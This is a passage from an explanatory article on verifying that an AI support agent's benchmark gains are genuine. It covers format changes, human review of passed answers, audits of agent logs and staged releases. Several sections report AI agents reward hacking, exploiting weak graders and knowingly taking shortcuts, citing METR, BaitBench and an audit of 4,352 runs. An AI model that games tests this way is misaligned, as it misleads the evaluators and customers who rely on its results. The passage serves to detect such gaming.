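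Testing each changed format requires another full run of both versions. Searching for useful changes takes more compute. On OfficeQA, CHASE used 689 million tokens during tuning, 2.4 times as many as the method it was built on. But once a useful change is in the archive, a team can apply it to any new version with one more test.

The changes have to be plausible in use. If the ticket system guarantees a field's name, an agent that relies on that name isn't cheating, and changing it would make the test unfair. Even fair changes can miss a shortcut that nobody thought of, and they don't expose a faulty grader unless the grading changes too.

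### Have people review a sample

Human review can catch problems that every automatic grader misses. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied code that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of it, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, so even a study of this size needs a lot of expert time.

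The most useful answers to review when comparing two versions are those on which the grader's verdict changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the new version passes 170 that the old one failed and fails 90 that the old one passed. If all the old version's passes were genuine and the whole 8-point gain were false, about 80 of the 170 new passes would be wrong. A random sample of 40 from those 170 would contain about 19 wrong answers, which careful reviewers should notice. Reviewers should also check some of the 90 losses, without knowing which version wrote which answer.

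A small random sample of all runs is less useful for finding rare exploits. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 agent runs that found four confirmed hacks, all on the same task. A reviewer who read 100 random runs would have had a 9% chance of seeing one. Exploits that rare couldn't explain an 8-point gain, but they could become common if training rewarded them. Because exploits can be concentrated in one task, spreading the sample over many tasks helps.

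Reviewers should read the agent's log as well as its answer. In BaitBench, a model examined runs judged to be reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs in at least 88% of these runs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. But logs can be incomplete, and a correct answer doesn't show that the agent reached it fairly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate exploits from passes that merely show a weak grader. The company needs this distinction to decide what to fix, but it should subtract both kinds of pass from the gain.

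### Release the new version in stages

The last check is to release the new version to some customers, chosen at random, and keep the others on the old one. This measures how the agent's own answers affect later tickets, which addresses Kearnes's objection to tests on past data. The company should assign versions by customer rather than by ticket, and give the two versions separate memories so that what one learns doesn't affect the other.

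It also needs a measure that doesn't come from the grader, such as the share of tickets that customers reopen within 30 days. Suppose it compares each customer's rate with that customer's rate before the release, and these changes have a standard deviation of 4 points. With six customers on each version, the standard error of the difference is

4 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 2.3 points

By the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors, the true effect would have to be about 6.5 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and somewhat larger because there are so few customers. With 100 customers on each version, an effect of 1.6 points would be enough. A company with 12 customers can use a staged release to catch a serious failure, but not to confirm a small gain.

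The company has to run two versions for weeks, and some customers will get the worse one. It can limit the harm by first running the new version silently, then releasing it to one or two customers before the full comparison, and by setting a rule for when to switch back.

Real outcomes can mislead too. A customer who gets a confident wrong answer may give up instead of reopening the ticket, so the trick that fooled the grader could also lower the reopening rate. Asking a random sample of customers a month later whether the problem was solved would help, although not all of them will reply. The company can also see whether a real gain fades by keeping some customers on the old version for several more months, but those customers will wait longer for the better service.
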